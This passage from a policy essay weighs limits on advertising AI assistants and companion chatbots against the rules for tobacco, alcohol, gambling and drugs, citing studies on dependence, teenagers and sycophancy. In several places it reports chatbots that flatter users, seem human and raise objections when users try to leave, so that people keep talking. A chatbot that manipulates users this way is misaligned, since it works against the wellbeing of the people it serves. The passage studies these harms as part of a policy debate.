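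In another study, 3% of participants said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That would be a major benefit if accurate, but the figure is self-reported, and critics have questioned the study's independence.

### Teenagers, and what remains unproved

Many teenagers use chatbots, but fewer use them as friends. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) cites one survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and another, of 1,060 teenagers, in which 33% had used AI companions for personal interaction, including friendship, emotional support and romance. In the latter survey, 12% had used companions for emotional support. Goutbeek cites a higher figure of 42% for high-school students who said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend. Several students could answer yes because of the same friend, so this figure doesn't show what share of students have such relationships.

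The participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and in the experiments on manipulative farewells were adults. The case for protecting teenagers therefore relies mainly on what psychologists know about adolescence and on individual tragedies. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show how often chatbots harm teenagers.

It is especially hard to establish how often AI assistants contribute to suicide. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a billion people use an assistant and their risk is average, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the assistant has no effect. Researchers would have to examine the conversations, or compare similar people with and without access, to estimate how many deaths the assistant caused or prevented. A single conversation can still show that a company's safeguards failed, which is why the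 transcripts in the Adam Raine case matter.

Chalkidis and Søgaard, who consider AI addiction a neglected risk, acknowledge that it is not a formal diagnosis and that there are no reliable figures on how common it is.

### How AI products compare with the four restricted products

The table compares typical use. The entries for AI are much less certain than the others, because researchers have studied smoking for more than 70 years and ChatGPT for only four.

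| Product | Harm in ordinary use | Dependence | Harm to others | Benefits | Variation between versions | Can the maker redesign it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Severe | Very common | Passive smoking | Few | Small for cigarettes | Only by replacing smoke with another way to deliver nicotine |
| Alcohol | Small for light drinkers, severe for heavy ones | A minority of drinkers | Road deaths and violence | Pleasure and company | Mainly strength | Yes, by reducing the alcohol |
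| Gambling | Usually small losses, sometimes ruinous ones | A minority of gamblers | Family debt | Entertainment | Large, from raffles to online slots | Yes, with slower games and lower limits |
| Prescription drugs | Side effects, from trivial to fatal | Common for a few types | Usually little | Often large | Very large | Slowly, with new trials |
| General AI assistants | Apparently small on average, with some severe cases | Some signs, frequency unknown | Possible help with crime | Large and practical | Large | Yes, often within days |
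| Companion chatbots | Mixed, with some severe cases | More signs, frequency unknown | Strain on families and partners | Comfort and practice at conversation | Large | Yes, but users may lose what they came for |

Companion chatbots resemble gambling more than tobacco. Most users probably come to little harm, a minority may lose control, and the company can identify that minority and adjust the product. General assistants such as ChatGPT do not closely resemble any of the four. Prescription drugs are the closest in the scale of their benefits, but using an assistant doesn't require a doctor's approval.

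Limiting the number of smokers was the obvious policy because cigarette companies could not make smoking safe by changing how cigarettes burn. An AI company can change how its assistant responds to lonely users for everyone at once, so the case for limiting the number of users is weaker, as long as somebody makes the company change the assistant.

### The public-health argument

The law professor Gaia Bernstein has made the most developed case for treating AI companions as a health problem, first in the Brookings commentary and then at greater length in a 2026 policy brief. Bernstein describes three kinds of harm. Chatbots without adequate safeguards may encourage suicide or sexually exploit children. Companies also design chatbots to keep people talking by flattering them and seeming human. Children who grow up with an endlessly patient companion may not learn to handle the disagreements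 and embarrassments of real friendship.

Bernstein argues that regulators should consider a product's impact on health, not only its maker's intentions. The current rules on intended use let a company avoid medical regulation by promising only friendship. Bernstein would make companies show before launch that an AI companion has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For companions already on sale, Bernstein compares a ban on use by minors to a product recall, in which the manufacturer can return to the market once it has fixed the problem.

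A company that makes its AI companion less addictive may lose users to one that does not, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. A rule that applies to all of them removes that reason.

Bernstein is more convincing on safeguards and design than on loneliness. The brief notes that the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spent with friends fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused it, though they could make it worse or harder to reverse. The brief also compares lacking social connection to smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That comparison shows that severe isolation is dangerous, but the trials of chatbots have found little or no change in loneliness.

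The brief says very little about advertising for AI companions. Its main proposals concern access and design, and a public-health approach does not have to include marketing limits just because tobacco policy did. But it could support them, because if a companion is unsafe enough to recall from children, the company should not advertise it to them before the recall.

Goutbeek connects the health argument to advertising inside assistants, which rewards the maker for longer conversations and for learning more about the user. Goutbeek would therefore ban advertising in AI products that people use for therapy or emotional support, unless the company can show that its product avoids both. One objection is that poorer users would lose free access. Goutbeek replies that chatbots with real medical benefits should go through medical approval and reach patients through the health system, and that nobody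 loses much if the rest disappear. This dismisses the loss too quickly, because an untested chatbot may still comfort someone at 2 a.m. and medical approval can take years. Goutbeek's fallback, a ban on paid influence within answers, would avoid most of this loss.

### The comparison with tobacco companies

In *We've been here before!* (2026), cognitive scientist Olivia Guest compares the conduct of AI companies with that of tobacco companies. Guest argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell their products, as other industries have done. In the 1990s, Philip Morris ran a ten-year campaign for "sound science" to create doubt about evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. Guest says that technology companies similarly fund researchers and institutes, and that the resulting conflicts of interest often go unmentioned. One of Guest's examples is the study of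 Replika and suicidal thoughts.

This comparison does not depend on chatbots being as dangerous as cigarettes, because a company can mislead people about a moderately harmful product, or even a useful one. But tobacco companies' past deception is not evidence that AI companies are deceiving people now. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness, and the researchers published the result, whereas tobacco companies hid their most damaging research.

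In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw a more limited lesson from the same history. They recount how tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Bommasani and colleagues expressly avoid suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. They conclude that companies know more about their products than anyone else does, so governments should require them to disclose risks and let independent experts check their claims.

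If the main danger is that companies will hide what they know, requiring them to publish their research is a better response than banning their advertising. The 1971 American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising did not make tobacco companies publish their research, and the public saw much of it only after the lawsuits of the 1990s. An AI company that could not advertise could likewise keep its data on compulsive use secret.

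### Objections from ITIF and Geist

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written by the analyst Alex Ambrose for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, rejects the comparison with tobacco and alcohol. Ambrose argues that cigarettes and alcohol harm children whatever the brand, because every brand contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ from one another. Ambrose also says that research does not support calling chatbot use an addiction, or show that chatbots damage health on a comparable scale.

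Both points are largely right, and they are strong reasons not to copy tobacco law, but they are not reasons to reject regulation in general. Goutbeek also emphasises that chatbots vary, but concludes that governments should push companies towards the safer designs. A product can cause dependence in some users before psychiatrists agree on a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues measured a specific warning sign, so the argument over the word "addiction" matters less.

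ITIF also defends flattery, citing the *Science* study of sycophancy as proof that people prefer it. That preference is weak evidence that flattery benefits people when the complaint is that the product makes them want something that does not help them. In the British trial, people's enjoyment of the warmer chatbots faded while their attachment grew, so asking them after one conversation would have been misleading. ITIF's argument that legislators have trouble defining flattery is stronger.

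Ambrose compares attachment to a chatbot with a child's affection for Elmo or an adult's for Taylor Swift. These one-sided relationships are common and often harmless. Unlike Elmo, however, a chatbot can store what a user said yesterday and generate objections when the user tries to end the conversation.

ITIF supports some regulation. It wants parental controls, clear labels on paid content, standards for chatbots that give professional advice, and more research. It also proposes a "child flag", a setting on a phone or computer that would signal to apps and websites that the user is a child. Parents would set it only once, and adults would not have to prove their age.

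In *Government Has a Choice*, law professor Michael Geist objects to a different policy, a Canadian ban on chatbots for children. He accepts that chatbots need regulation but argues that a ban would require age checks across a growing range of services, since AI is now part of search engines and office software. Children would lose help with homework and health questions, he says, and some would switch to unmoderated models on their own laptops or to foreign services with no safety staff. He also points to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, where about 70% of the children who had used the platforms still had access to at least one after three months.

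These are strong objections to an access ban, but most do not apply to a limit on advertising. A 15-year-old who never sees an advertisement for ChatGPT can still use it for chemistry homework, and has no reason to look for a less safe alternative. Age checks are also less of a problem, because a rule could cover only children's media and accounts that a platform already knows belong to minors. Defining a chatbot would still be difficult, and a rule that covered every product with AI features could stop Apple from advertising a phone.

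Geist would instead make companies disclose their safety policies, strengthen privacy law and create an enforceable duty to act responsibly, with different designs for different ages. These measures would stop a company from advertising an AI girlfriend to 15-year-olds only if the duty to act responsibly covered marketing.

### Information, competition and word of mouth

People can learn things they need to know from advertising. A parent might learn from a commercial that one assistant has better parental controls than another, and someone who is nearly blind might learn that an assistant can describe what is in front of a phone's camera. But a buyer learns almost nothing from a slogan like "The AI companion who cares", and a rule like France's for alcohol advertising would ban such slogans while still allowing factual information.

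Buyers also lack independent information for comparing AI companions. Goutbeek proposes a safety rating modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars up to five stars after crash tests. When the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, sales collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Similar ratings for AI companions would give companies a reason to advertise safety, but a complete advertising ban would prevent the companies with the best ratings from doing so.

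A ban would also help companies that people already know. Suppose an established assistant gains 100,000 new users a month, 10,000 of them through advertising, and a new competitor gains 10,000, 8,000 of them through advertising. If a ban stops all the sign-ups from advertising, the established company gains 90,000 users a month and the newcomer gains 2,000. The newcomer's share of new users falls from 9% to 2%, even though the established company loses more users.

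Google could still promote Gemini to people who use its search engine and phones. A ban that ignored this kind of promotion would favour the largest companies even more. Bommasani and colleagues warn generally against burdensome rules that give established companies an unfair advantage. The concern is weaker for a ban on marketing AI companions to children, because governments don't need to protect competition to attract lonely 13-year-olds.

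Some AI products need very little advertising. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch, but OpenAI did not run its first television commercial until February 2025, more than two years after the launch. People can also become attached to an AI without seeing it advertised as a companion. Goutbeek notes that people who come to rely on an AI as a friend or partner often start by using it for work. An advertisement for help with spreadsheets could therefore lead to a relationship that neither the user nor the company planned.

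This makes it hard to estimate what a ban would prevent. Suppose an advertising campaign persuades 1,000 adults to use a warm chatbot instead of a colder one. If the British estimate applies, about 43 more of them will show signs of dependency. If the campaign only moves 1,000 people from one warm chatbot to another, the number with signs of dependency will not change. Nobody has published evidence on which of these cases is closer to what happens.

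Rules about design avoid this uncertainty because they apply no matter how the user found the product. A law against guilt-inducing farewells protects someone who heard about the app from a friend as well as someone who saw an ad. Kirk and colleagues' experiment also suggests that companies could reduce attachment by making a model less warm without making it less helpful, since users rated the warmer and colder versions as about equally helpful.

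Design rules are harder to enforce than advertising limits. Billboards are public, but harmful conversations happen in private, may develop over months and may occur in only some languages. American courts may also treat some design rules as limits on speech. Advertising limits are therefore most useful for harms that begin with the advertisement, such as those caused by a false promise of treatment or an invitation to a child, while design rules are most useful for harms that develop during use.

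### Four possible limits

A general ban on advertising AI assistants would be a poor policy even if courts allowed it. It would keep useful information from hundreds of millions of people and protect ChatGPT from competitors. The harm it is meant to prevent looks small on average, and advertising may not cause it. The case for banning all advertising of companion chatbots is better, because their benefits are less certain and the signs of dependence are stronger. But the evidence is still too weak to justify such a ban for adults. A long trial that found lasting harm from companions, together with evidence that advertisements attract the people most at risk, would justify one.

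A ban on marketing companions to children has a much better balance of costs and benefits. Adults would still see advertisements, parents could still learn about the products, and children would lose little useful information. Because general assistants can also act as companions, the rule would have to cover them too, and it could do so based on what each advertisement offers. A company could advertise help with algebra to a 14-year-old, but not a friend who is always there or a boyfriend who never gets angry. ITIF's child flag could help enforce the rule, since the signal that lets websites block adult content could also let advertising platforms block these advertisements. The ban would not reach children who hear about companions from friends, so it could only supplement rules on design.

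Requiring evidence for advertising claims would cost honest companies the least. Suppose a company advertises that its companion "reduces loneliness". It could cite the experiment with a 15-minute conversation, but many customers would take the claim to mean lasting relief, and the 21-day trial found none. The company would have to run a longer trial or make a more modest claim, such as "many people feel less lonely after a chat". Either would leave the public better informed. The rule would not affect slogans too vague to test or make the companion safer.

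Limits on advertising in publicly owned space are easy to introduce but narrow in scope. In January 2026 Amsterdam's council voted to ban advertisements for meat and for fossil-fuel products, including flights and petrol cars, from the city's public spaces. The bans began on 1 May and cover places such as billboards and tram stops. Companies can still sell these products in the city and advertise them online, on television and in newspapers.

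A similar ban on advertising companion chatbots would have kept Friend's posters out of the New York subway, where passengers could not skip them. It would do little to reduce use, because AI companies can reach the same passengers on their phones. Amsterdam's council banned advertisements for meat and air travel mainly because of their effect on the climate rather than any harm to customers. A city that took a similar view of data centres' electricity use could remove advertisements for every AI assistant. Voters might support that, but its purpose would not be to protect lonely people from chatbots.
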